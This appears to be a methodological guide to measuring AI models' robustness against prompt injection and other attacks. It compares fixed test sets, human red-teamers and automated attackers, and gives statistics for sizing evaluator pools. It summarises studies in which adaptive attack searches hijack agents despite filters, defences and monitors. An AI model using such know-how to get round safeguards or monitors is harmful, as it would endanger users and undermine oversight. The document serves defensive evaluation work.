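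## Deciding when a fixed automatic test set will do

Recruiting new evaluators for every retrained model is slow and expensive, so a company can run a fixed test set instead. The fixed set is the better instrument for some claims, but for others its score is a poor guide to how the model would hold up against an attacker. A company can also run live attacks more cheaply with an *automated attacker*, which is software, usually built on a language model, that writes an attack, checks the result and tries again.

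### What a fixed set does better

A fixed set gives every model the same inputs, so the company can compare two models item by item. Suppose version A fails 100 of 1,000 questions and version B fails 80. If each version had faced its own 1,000 questions, two equally good versions would show a gap that large about one time in eight by chance. But on the same 1,000 questions, the company may find that both versions fail 70, A alone fails another 30, and B alone fails another 10. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven only about once in 450 tests.

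Fixed sets are also cheap. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. Using AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and attacks, they tried seven fixed attack texts on 130 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Software could repeat those 910 trials for ten models. They also hired seven experts to attack four of the models, which took 144 hours and cost about $20,000.

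Anyone can repeat a fixed test or rescore it under another rule. Zhang and colleagues first counted an attack as successful only if the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted, then rescored the same trials to include attempts in which the agent got a detail wrong. No success rate rose by more than 6.2 percentage points. A company can also rescore the transcripts of a live evaluation, but the evaluators chose each attempt after seeing earlier results, so they might have tried different attacks under another rule.

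### Where a fixed set fails

A fixed test set doesn't adapt when the model changes, so it can overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, several of which had looked nearly perfect against ready-made attacks. In one test, AgentDojo's standard attack hijacked an undefended agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios. Adding PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, cut that to zero. The researchers then ran an automated search that tried up to 800 wordings per scenario and learned from each result. It succeeded in every scenario without the filter and in 71% with it.

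Some of that gap comes from repeated tries, since the standard attack had only one wording. But most successful searches were short, and half of those against the filtered agent took 46 tries or fewer.

Once a fixed set is public, its items may also leak into the training data of later models. Even training on similar attacks can be enough to inflate a score. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, reported that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Something similar may have happened with the human adversarial questions in the 2021 question-answering trial. Even a private set leaks slowly if a team keeps picking whichever version of its model scores best on it.

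Finally, a fixed test set becomes less useful as models stop failing it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to put its operator's instructions above conflicting ones from users or outside text. The share of attacks it resisted in one of OpenAI's internal test sets rose from 44% to 100%, so no later model can score higher on that set.

A test set can become too small to detect further improvement long before scores reach 100%. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors, one in 20, but takes about a hundred times as many examples to detect.

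### Measuring how adversarial sets age

Adversarial questions start out harder than ordinary ones, but they also lose their difficulty over time. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) proposed a measure called AdvScore to track this in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* It compares models with people, because a question that everybody fails may be a bad question. The researchers used 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models to score four sets of questions.

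They began with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each person or AI model a skill β, and each question a difficulty θ and a discrimination γ, which is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. Then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

so someone whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The score combines three quantities:

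AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's chance, where "skilled" means above average for their group. The penalty δ is larger when highly skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may mean the question is ambiguous. The bonus κ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. A positive AdvScore means people still do better than models.

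| Set | Margin μ | Penalty δ | Bonus κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, the researchers' own trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe, the 2018 Quizbowl questions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2, true-or-false claims from a game | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step general knowledge questions | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

Sung and colleagues also calculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding that year's new models each time. TrickMe scored highest in 2020 and then fell steeply. FM2 and Bamboogle have scored below zero since 2022, so a model that does well on them may be no better than the people these sets were meant to favour. AdvQA declined least.

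AdvQA had some advantages, though. Its questions date from 2023, so models had less time to train on them, and experts helped cut 399 questions to 182. Teams of trivia experts and crowdworkers answered AdvQA, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. A weaker group of people lowers the margin even if the models stay the same.

### Sets built from one model's failures

A test set can be hard for models in general and still be unfair to one of them. Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs. Model A fails 1,000 of them and model B fails a different 1,000, so the two are equally robust. Model C fails 200, all of which A also fails. Evaluators attack A, and the researchers build a fixed test set from A's 1,000 failures.

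| Model | Accuracy on all 10,000 inputs | Accuracy on the set built from A's failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 98% | 80% |

B scores 100% on the set and A scores zero. B also outscores C, although B fails five times as often as C. In practice, models share many failures, which reduces the bias. If A's and B's failures were independent, B would score 90%, but A would still score zero.

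Adding B's failures to the set would give A and B the same score of 50%. But a new model D that failed on 1,000 other inputs would then score 100%.

Bowman and Dahl argue that such sets reward researchers for building models that are "different without being better". The sets leave out whatever the original model could already do, so they can't show whether a newer model has lost that ability. A newer model can therefore top the ranking by making mistakes that the original model didn't make.

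Phang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using software instead of human question writers. They took four ordinary test sets, used one model at a time to filter out the questions that were easy for it, and tested 18 models on the rest. Almost every model ranked lower when a copy of the same pretrained model was used to filter the questions, and most dropped several places. The only exceptions were among the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom of the ranking.

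The rest of the ranking was unstable too. On MNLI, whose questions have three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the questions selected with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. With scores that close together, a few questions can reorder the models. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the selected questions. Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a set's difficulty by the model that helped build it.

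Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary fixed sets, with better labels and more or harder examples. But they also think occasional live contests between systems can be useful, which Bowman defended again in his 2022 talk abstract. Such contests remove the selection bias, because each model faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. In the example, A and B would score about the same if evaluators were equally good at finding each model's weaknesses.

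Human evaluators give each model different inputs, so the models can't be compared item by item, and differences between evaluators add noise. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded with no defence and 32.5% succeeded with a filter in place. Since a filter that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, the two challenges probably drew different people, or people who had found a working attack kept submitting variations of it. The 2021 trial limited both problems by assigning evaluators at random and capping the number of questions each could submit.

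### The same systems under all three tests

Zhang and colleagues tested one defence with both fixed attacks and human experts. The defence converts outside text into an image before the agent reads it. Models read such images well but are less likely to follow instructions in them. The table shows the share of task-and-goal combinations in which at least one attack worked, with and without the defence.

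| Model | Fixed attacks | Human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 47.6% → 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |

For Haiku, the number of combinations on which the fixed attacks worked fell from two out of 130 to one, which is no evidence of a gain. The number on which the human attacks worked fell from 41 out of 42 to three. For GPT-5.4 mini, the fixed attacks showed a nearly fourfold gain, while the human attacks showed just over twofold. Because the fixed attacks understated the gain for one model and overstated it for the other, a company can't correct a fixed score with a standard multiplier.

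The human rates are higher partly because the experts had far more chances. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and the researchers took the 386 that had worked at least once and replayed them on every combination. The human attacks also covered only banking tasks, while the fixed ones covered four kinds of work. Haiku's 97.6% also depends on the researchers' instruction to the agent to act without asking for clarification. In the trials they report without that instruction, no attack succeeded.

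Guo and colleagues had 127 paid people attack GPT-5 Mini and its retrained version live. The share of tasks on which someone broke the model fell by about two thirds, from 36.2% to 11.7%, although people made an average of 52 attempts per task against the new version and 33 against the old one. The success rate per attempt fell by nearly three quarters, from 1.5% to 0.4%. On fixed test sets, the retraining had removed every failure on OpenAI's internal set but only a quarter on the public set CyberSecEval 2. The fixed sets covered different kinds of attack, while the live tasks were of the same types as the retraining data, so the live gain may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

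The live test also suggested that a monitor, a second check on each of the retrained model's answers, helps more than the fixed tests had shown. On fixed sets, safeguards of this kind added little robustness and made the model less capable. In the live test, people broke 11.7% of tasks (about 31) without the monitor and 7.1% (about 19) with it. That difference could be chance, but an automated attacker also made slower progress against the monitored model. The researchers did not run that attacker on the original GPT-5 Mini, so its results can't be used to measure how much the retraining improved robustness.

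### Automated attackers against people

In late 2025, human attackers as a group still outperformed automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared the people in their contest with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The standard fixed attack succeeded in none of them, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each. The comparison favored people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

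By July 2026 an automated attacker had outperformed people on one set of scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had attacked AI agents, removed the human attacks, and had software write new ones against GPT-5.1. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people had, even with a single attack that it couldn't test first. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, succeeded in far more scenarios than the people.

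OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the contest on GPT-5.6, none worked. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its live attempts. The researchers had also kept some attacks out of training, including the strongest ones and whole types of task. Between 11% and just under half of these succeeded, depending on the set. GPT-5.6's failure rate therefore ranged from zero to almost half, depending on the attacks used.

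GPT-Red is no longer an independent test of GPT-5.6, because the model has trained against it. The live rate of just under 4% may therefore understate how often other attackers would succeed, although the researchers note that they tested the model without the extra protections it would have when deployed. Testing with a human or automated attacker that uses different methods would better show how much of the gain is general.

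Results from September 2026 are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues also tested two automated attackers on Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Adding the automated attacks to the human ones raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 47.6% to 83.3%, so the software exposed many weaknesses that the experts had missed. Against Haiku 4.5, it added nothing to the 97.6% that people had reached. A company using only one kind of attacker would have underestimated how vulnerable at least one of these models was.

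People still seem to have an advantage when nobody has defined the problem yet. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. The team also trained GPT-Red less on long conversations, images and getting chatbots to give forbidden answers. In another test, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against a real AI agent running an office vending machine, including changing a price, but people had chosen the target and written the goals.

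*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to human and automated attackers, and draws a similar contrast. People can use judgement to turn context into a plan of attack, while automated attackers need detailed specifications but can work on any interface or model. Chouldechova and colleagues also consider manual work critical for discovering new kinds of attack, and note that heavily automated testing starts to resemble a benchmark.

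### Matching the test to the claim

In the table below, A is the old version of a model and B the new one.

| Claim | Main instrument | When to add another |
|---|---|---|
| B makes fewer mistakes than A in ordinary use | A fixed random sample of ordinary inputs | Add live attacks if a rare failure would be serious |
| B has not brought back known failures | A fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier versions | Add live attacks if B trained on those attacks or similar ones |
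| B is harder for people to break than A | Human evaluators attacking both versions under the same rules | Add a fixed set, chosen without using either model, to check for new weaknesses item by item |
| B is harder than A for an attacker with plenty of computing power | An automated attacker that adapts to each version separately | Add people, or a different automated attacker, if B trained against the first one |
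| Nobody is likely to find a way to break B | Human and automated attackers together | Always use both, and replay every successful attack on the final version |
| Models have improved at a task over several years | A fixed set, with human answers to show whether it has aged | Add live attacks once the best models score near the top |

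## Choosing the number of evaluators when the result is an average

When the result is an average, such as the share of attempts that succeed, adding evaluators from the same population tends to bring a single study's result closer to the true value without changing the expected result. Published gains also tend to be larger in studies with few evaluators, because a gain in a small study has to be big to count as a discovery. The next section covers results that depend on the best attacker, which behave differently.

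### More people or more attempts

In the example from the first section, 20 evaluators each made 20 attempts on version A and succeeded 20% of the time. An evaluator's measured success rate can differ from the population average because people differ in skill, and because anyone can be lucky or unlucky over 20 attempts. Let B be the variance in true success rates between evaluators, and W the variance between single attempts by the same evaluator. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)

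Luck averages out over m attempts, so one evaluator's measured rate has a variance of B + W/m. Averaging over n evaluators who work separately divides that by n:

variance of the average = B/n + W/(nm)

More attempts per evaluator reduce W/(nm) but don't change B/n. If the 20 evaluators are unusually skilful, a thousand more attempts from them will only give a more precise measurement of their unusual skill.

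Suppose evaluators succeed on 20% of their attempts on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so many of them succeed on between 8% and 32% of attempts. Then B is 0.12², or 0.0144. The total variance of a single attempt is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so W is 0.16 − 0.0144, or 0.1456. The table shows the standard error, which is the typical distance between a study's result and the true average.

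| Evaluators | Attempts each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |

Forty people who make ten attempts each give about the same precision as 20 people who never stop.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how much more alike results from the same evaluator are than results from different evaluators. It equals B/(B + W), which is 0.09 here. At zero, knowing who made an attempt doesn't help predict whether it succeeded. At one, each person either always succeeds or always fails, so a second attempt by the same person adds no information.

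If all nm attempts were independent, the variance of the average would be (B + W)/(nm). Dividing the real variance by that figure gives the *design effect*, the factor by which repeated attempts from the same evaluators inflate the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

When each person makes 20 attempts, even a correlation as low as 0.09 produces a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.09, or 2.7. The company's 400 attempts therefore give about as much information as 148 independent ones, and the confidence interval for version A widens from 16–24% to about 13–27%.

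A correlation of 0.09 is realistic for at least one task where each trial has two possible outcomes. In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) reanalysed eight psychology and neuroscience data sets. In one of them, 504 people each drew 100 cards from four decks, two of which paid better. The published standard deviations imply an intraclass correlation of 0.09 for whether a person chose one of the better decks. Breaking a model is a different skill from picking cards, so a company should estimate the correlation from its own evaluators where it can.

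Baker and colleagues also tested smaller pools by repeatedly drawing random subsets of people and trials from the card data and calculating how well they could detect a preference for the good decks in each. With 40 trials per person instead of 5, they could detect the preference just as well with 200 people as with 400. Increasing the trials from 40 to 100 with the same 200 people helped little.

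In the same data, people chose mostly from the bad decks for about the first 20 trials and mostly from the good ones in the last 40, because they were learning. An evaluator may likewise learn a model's weaknesses and succeed more often on the fiftieth attempt than on the fifth. So the number of attempts per person can change the expected result, even though the number of people doesn't. A fair comparison needs the same limit on attempts for both versions.

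The best number of attempts also depends on cost. If recruiting and training an evaluator costs R and each attempt costs A, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

m = √((R/A) × (W/B))

In the example, W is about ten times B. If an additional evaluator costs as much as 40 attempts, it is best for each evaluator to make about 20 attempts. If cheaper training reduces that cost to ten attempts, the company should hire more people and ask each for about ten.

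### How many evaluators a comparison needs

Suppose version B's true failure rate is 9 points below version A's, roughly the gain in the 2021 question-answering trial. The standard deviation between evaluators' measured rates is 15 points, slightly more than the 12 points for their true rates, because chance affects each person's score over 20 attempts. If n evaluators attack each version and nobody attacks both, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/n).

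By the usual convention, a gain is *statistically significant* if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. When two versions are equally robust, that happens about 5% of the time. *Power* is the chance that a study will get a significant result when the gain is real, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For that, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors, so

n = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 9)² ≈ 44

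The company needs about 44 evaluators per version, or 88 in total. Software that allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation will add a person or two.

The number of evaluators needed depends heavily on the assumed gain. If the true gain is 4.5 points rather than 9, the company needs four times as many people, about 175 per version. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) warns against two common ways of choosing the assumed gain. One is to take it from small earlier studies, whose estimates tend to be too large, for reasons explained below. The other is to use the smallest gain that would matter to the company, which may be much larger than the gain it achieved. The paper recommends using all the outside evidence available and trying a range of plausible values.

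A pilot test also gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If ten pilot evaluators produce a standard deviation of 15 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 27, and each version would need anywhere from about 20 to 145 evaluators. A company that can afford only a few dozen people should still do the calculation, since it may show that the study isn't worth running.

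Ranking several models can take fewer people than measuring the gaps between them. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared text-to-speech systems for Indian languages using different numbers of raters, and checked each ranking against the one from the full evaluation. About 200 raters were enough for a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with five systems, and about 100 with seven, where a correlation of 1 means an identical order. But the confidence intervals around the systems' scores were still wide with that many raters, so the order of two systems with similar scores remained uncertain. Preferences between voices may vary more or less than success at breaking models, so these numbers of raters don't carry over to an adversarial evaluation.

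### Letting each evaluator attack both versions

In a *separate* design, each evaluator attacks one version, as in the 2021 trial. In a *crossed* design, each evaluator attacks both versions, and the company averages the differences between each person's two scores. A skilful evaluator raises both scores, so most of the effect of general skill cancels out.

How much cancels depends on the correlation r between people's scores on the two versions. The standard deviation of the differences is 15 × √(2(1 − r)). If r is 0.5, this is again 15 points, and the number of evaluators needed for 80% power is

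(2.8 × 15 / 9)² ≈ 22

That is 22 people in total, compared with 88. Each has to work twice as long, so the number of attempts falls by half rather than three quarters.

The company can't assume a correlation of 0.5, however, because luck in the scores limits how strongly they can correlate. With 20 attempts on each version and the variances above, r cannot exceed about 0.66, even if the same people are best against both versions. With five attempts on each, the limit falls to about 0.33. Additional attempts therefore help more in a crossed design, at least until the luck has mostly averaged out.

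The remaining variation is in the gain itself. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that general differences between people cancel out in a crossed comparison, but differences in how people respond to the change do not. In the earlier timing example, the switch to classifier B made Dana faster and Eli slower. Finding out which response is more typical requires more evaluators.

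Crossing also introduces the problem of *carry-over*, in which attacking one version changes how well an evaluator does against the other. The standard analysis assumes that there is none. If half the evaluators start with each version and carry-over is equal in both directions, it cancels out of the average gain. Otherwise,

measured gain = true gain + (c − d)/2

where c is the number of points by which practice on B raises later scores on A, and d is the number of points by which practice on A raises later scores on B.

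Suppose B is the more robust version. As with the injury classifiers, practice on B probably helps evaluators more against A than practice on A helps them against B, so c might be 6 points and d only 2. The company would then measure a gain of 11 points when the true gain is 9. Adding evaluators won't remove this error, because the carry-over biases every study in the same direction.

The check suggested for the injury experiments compares only the version each person attacked first. Here it would leave 11 evaluators per version and a power of about 29%, so it would detect only a large bias. A company that expects strong carry-over may do better with a separate design and more people.

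The injury experiments by Ziegler and colleagues had a crossed design, in which each contractor worked through the four classifiers in a random order. The researchers collected 14 days of data so that everyone could spend at least three days on each classifier. Returning to each classifier several times spreads any general improvement in the contractors' skill over all four, but it doesn't prevent carry-over between classifiers.

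### The tasks are a sample too

Evaluators usually attack a model through particular tasks, such as asking questions about a given passage or trying to make an agent leak a given file. If everyone works on the same ten tasks, the result depends on those tasks as well as on the evaluators, because a change to the model may help a great deal on some tasks and not at all on others.

When n evaluators all attack both versions on the same g tasks,

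variance of the gain = P/n + Q/g + R/(ng)

where P is the variance in the gain between evaluators, Q is the variance in the gain between tasks, and R is everything left over, including luck. Adding evaluators does nothing to Q/g. If the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten tasks leave a standard error of at least 4.7 points. Even with unlimited evaluators, the company would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a true gain of 9 points on tasks in general.

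Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Clark warned that researchers who tested people on a few words often drew conclusions about language as a whole. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that the usual tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. With the usual 5% threshold, at least half of all studies of an effect that doesn't exist would then produce a false positive.

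Researchers still tend to use many people and few items. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 items. They advise increasing whichever sample is much smaller, provided people and items vary about equally. Adding ten tasks to an existing ten will usually help far more than adding ten evaluators to an existing 300.

Giving each evaluator different tasks is even better, if enough tasks are available. With 30 people and 15 tasks each, a shared list contains only 15 tasks, while separate lists contain 450 in total. Judd and colleagues show that separate lists always give more power for the same number of responses. Finding enough tasks is easy when they are Wikipedia passages, but much harder in tests of safeguards, where each task may need an expert to write it and a clear rule for judging success. Nasr and colleagues,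 for example, compared people and software on only 29 scenarios.

Choosing similar evaluators or similar tasks also reduces the variance, but then the result applies only to people or tasks of that kind.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, disagrees that researchers should think of their items as a random sample. It objects that papers recommending dozens or hundreds of items have paid little attention to how to choose them, and argues that researchers should concentrate on choosing items that produce an effect for the reason they have in mind. The objection is partly right for adversarial evaluations, because a list of tasks that a company's staff thought of is hardly a random sample of what attackers will try, and the formula can't correct for a badly chosen list. But a few carefully chosen tasks can only show that a change works on those tasks, so a company that claims a general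 gain in robustness still needs many tasks.

### Why small pools exaggerate gains

Suppose again that the company uses the separate design and the true gain is 9 points, but it can afford only ten evaluators per version. The standard error is 6.7 points, so an estimate has to reach 13.1 points to be significant. Even an estimate of exactly 9 points would be inconclusive. A study can find a significant gain only if chance makes the gain look much larger than it is.

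Gelman and Carlin call the size of this error the *exaggeration ratio*: how many times larger than the true effect a statistically significant estimate is on average. To calculate it, researchers assume a true effect D and a standard error s, and simulate many studies of the same size. They discard the results that are not significant, average the size of the rest and divide by D. The power comes from a formula:

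power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. With D = 9 and s = 6.7, the power is 27%. The next table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes.

| Evaluators per version | Power | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 13.1 points | 17.2 points | 1.9 |
| 20 | 48% | 9.3 points | 13.0 points | 1.4 |
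| 44 | 80% | 6.3 points | 10.1 points | 1.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.2 points | 9.1 points | 1.0 |

In every row, the average over all studies, significant or not, is still 9 points. The exaggeration appears only when studies without significant results are left out. If ten companies make the same improvement and publish only significant results, readers will see perhaps three reports of a gain of around 17 points when each company uses ten evaluators per version, and about eight reports of a gain of around 10 points when each uses 44.

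Gelman and Carlin argue that a significant result from a small study does not show that the effect is strong, and that whether a study is small depends on the size of the effect. One of their examples is a study of 2,972 participants, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on births suggested that any true difference would be well under one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, significant results from a study of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would be in the wrong direction.

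With ten evaluators per version and a true gain of 9 points, a significant result would almost never point in the wrong direction. The company could be confident that version B was more robust, but not that it was 17 points more robust.

Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect, even if nobody tests for significance. Suppose a company trains five equally robust versions and has ten evaluators attack each. The version with the best score will appear about 5.5 points more robust than the average of the five. With 44 evaluators per version, the gap shrinks to about 2.6 points. In either case, the company can remove this bias by testing the chosen version again with new evaluators and reporting only the new result.

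Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that it helps neither with designing studies nor with interpreting them. He would rather teach researchers to calculate the smallest effect that could be significant, which is the third column of the table. Gelman replied that he still recommends the exaggeration ratio to others, although he seldom uses it himself because he rarely selects results by their significance. He also thinks that nearly every study should begin with some analysis of what its design can show. Both accept that selecting significant results inflates the estimated effects. A company can easily report both the ratio and the smallest significant gain, and the latter can be calculated without guessing the true gain.

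### When there are too few successes to time

Time per success is an exception to the rule that pool size does not change the expected result. Suppose a version takes two hours to break on average, and the company pays for ten hours of attacks. It expects five successes but may get four or six by chance. The time per success would be 2.5 hours with four successes and 1.67 hours with six. These average 2.08 hours, slightly more than the true two hours, because losing a success lengthens the time by more than gaining one shortens it.

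The gap grows when the company allows for every possible number of successes. If successes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A study with no successes has no time per success. The other studies report an average of 2.58 hours, which is 29% too long. About 12% of them have only one or two successes, which gives a time of at least five hours. The overstatement falls to 13% with ten expected successes and 6% with 20.

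This bias makes robustness gains look larger, because evaluators succeed less often against the more robust version. Suppose version A takes one hour to break on average and version B takes two, and the company spends ten hours on each. It expects ten successes against A and five against B. The true ratio of breaking times is 2, but the average measured ratio is about 2.6. With forty hours on each version, the average falls to 2.1.

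Successes per hour have no such bias, and a study with no successes can report zero. If the company prefers to report a time, it can divide the hours by the number of successes plus one. In the example with five expected successes, this gives an average of 1.99 hours, which is almost exactly right. It also gives a usable figure when nobody succeeds. Neither method makes a single study with five successes precise, so the company should also report the number of successes.

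These figures assume that successes are independent. If a few skilful people produce most of them, the total depends heavily on whether those people are in the pool, and both the bias and the uncertainty are larger. The smaller injury experiment had roughly 25 successes against the final classifier. If those were independent, the average time would be only about 4% too long, a much smaller problem than its wide confidence interval.

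## Choosing the number of evaluators when one success is enough

When the result is whether anyone broke the model, each additional evaluator makes a break more likely, so the expected result depends on the number of evaluators. Adding evaluators to a test that reports an average mainly brings the result closer to the true value.

Suppose each of n evaluators has the same chance p of breaking a model in the time allowed, and they work independently. One evaluator fails with probability 1 − p, two both fail with probability (1 − p)², and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

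P(at least one break) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The next table compares two versions of a model. Each evaluator has a 4% chance of breaking the old version and a 1% chance of breaking the new one.

| Evaluators per version | Chance that someone breaks the old version | Chance that someone breaks the new version | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 4.0 |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 24 points | 3.5 |
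| 50 | 87% | 39% | 48 points | 2.2 |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% | 5 points | 1.1 |

Every row compares the same two versions, but retraining seems to have achieved a lot or almost nothing depending on how many evaluators the company hired. With very few evaluators, usually nobody breaks either version, and with 300, somebody almost always breaks each one. The difference between the versions' chances of being broken is largest at about 45 evaluators per version.

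The company wouldn't see these percentages, because each pool gives only one yes-or-no result. Even with 50 evaluators per version, there is only a 53% chance that someone breaks the old version and nobody breaks the new one. There is a 34% chance that both break, an 8% chance that neither does, and a 5% chance that only the new one does.

Counting the evaluators who succeed makes better use of the same test. With 300 evaluators per version, the company would expect about 12 to succeed against the old version and 3 against the new one. It could then compare the two success rates using the methods for averages, and put them into the formula to estimate the result for a pool of any other size. For example, if 1,000 similar attackers try to break the new version after its release, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

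### A comparison that does not depend on pool size

A version's *survival chance* is the chance that nobody in the pool breaks it, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The logarithm of this is n × ln(1 − p). If both pools are the same size, n cancels when one logarithm is divided by the other:

ln(old survival chance) / ln(new survival chance) = ln 0.96 / ln 0.99 ≈ 4.06

The two logarithms are −0.41 and −0.10 with 10 evaluators, −2.04 and −0.50 with 50, and −12.2 and −3.0 with 300. Their ratio is always close to 4, the ratio of the evaluators' chances of success, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

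This result still holds when evaluators differ in skill, as long as the company picks them at random and counts each person once; p is then the average chance. But companies rarely recruit at random. Suppose a company always hires the same two experts first, and retraining mainly blocked the tricks that less skilled people use. Each expert's chance of breaking the model falls from 20% for the old version to 15% for the new one, while everyone else's falls from 4% to 1%. The ratio is then 1.4 with only the two experts, 1.9 with a pool of 10, 3.0 with 50 and 3.8 with 300.

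Evaluators who share ideas also change the ratio. If 50 people all try the same thing, they count as one evaluator. Against the old version, 50 people who talk to each other might try as many different ideas as 25 independent people. Against the new version, few approaches may still look promising, so the same 50 might try only as many as 10 independent people. The ratio would then be about 10 instead of 4.

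*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a correction for near-duplicate attacks that gives a rough idea of the problem. It measures the overlap between two attacks as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring components that every attack has. If n equally weighted attacks all overlap by the same amount ρ, they count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

distinct attacks. This is n divided by the design effect from the previous section, with overlap in place of the intraclass correlation. With an overlap of 0.1, 50 attacks count as 8.5 and 300 count as only 9.7. The total can never exceed 10. The same discount may not fit a pool of people exactly, since two evaluators can have similar ideas and still succeed on different tasks. But it suggests that hiring people who don't know each other's methods can be worth more than hiring many more people.

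### Best-of-many and single-attempt rates

The same problem arises when one evaluator or program tries the same goal many times. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a best-of-many rate, which counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded, estimates something different from a single-attempt rate.

In experiments on 100 harmful requests, about 20% of single attempts succeeded under most of the settings tested. The best-of-many rate varied a great deal between those same settings because the chances of success were spread differently over the requests.

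Two models can look equally robust on single attempts but very different after 50. Suppose that 20 of the 100 requests always succeed against the first model and the other 80 never do. Its success rate is 20% for both a single attempt and the best of 50. If every request succeeds one time in five against the second model, its single-attempt rate is also 20%, but its best-of-50 rate is almost 100%.

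With another set of 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a best-of-50 rate of 83%. An earlier study reported a single-attempt rate of 31% for the same requests and the same model, a small version of Llama 2. The judges and settings differed, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap. The earlier study used its single-attempt rate as the baseline for 17 attack methods, but allowed each method about 50 tries. The highest rate it reported for any method on this model was 88%, which is 57 percentage points above the single-attempt rate but only 5 points above the best-of-50 rate.

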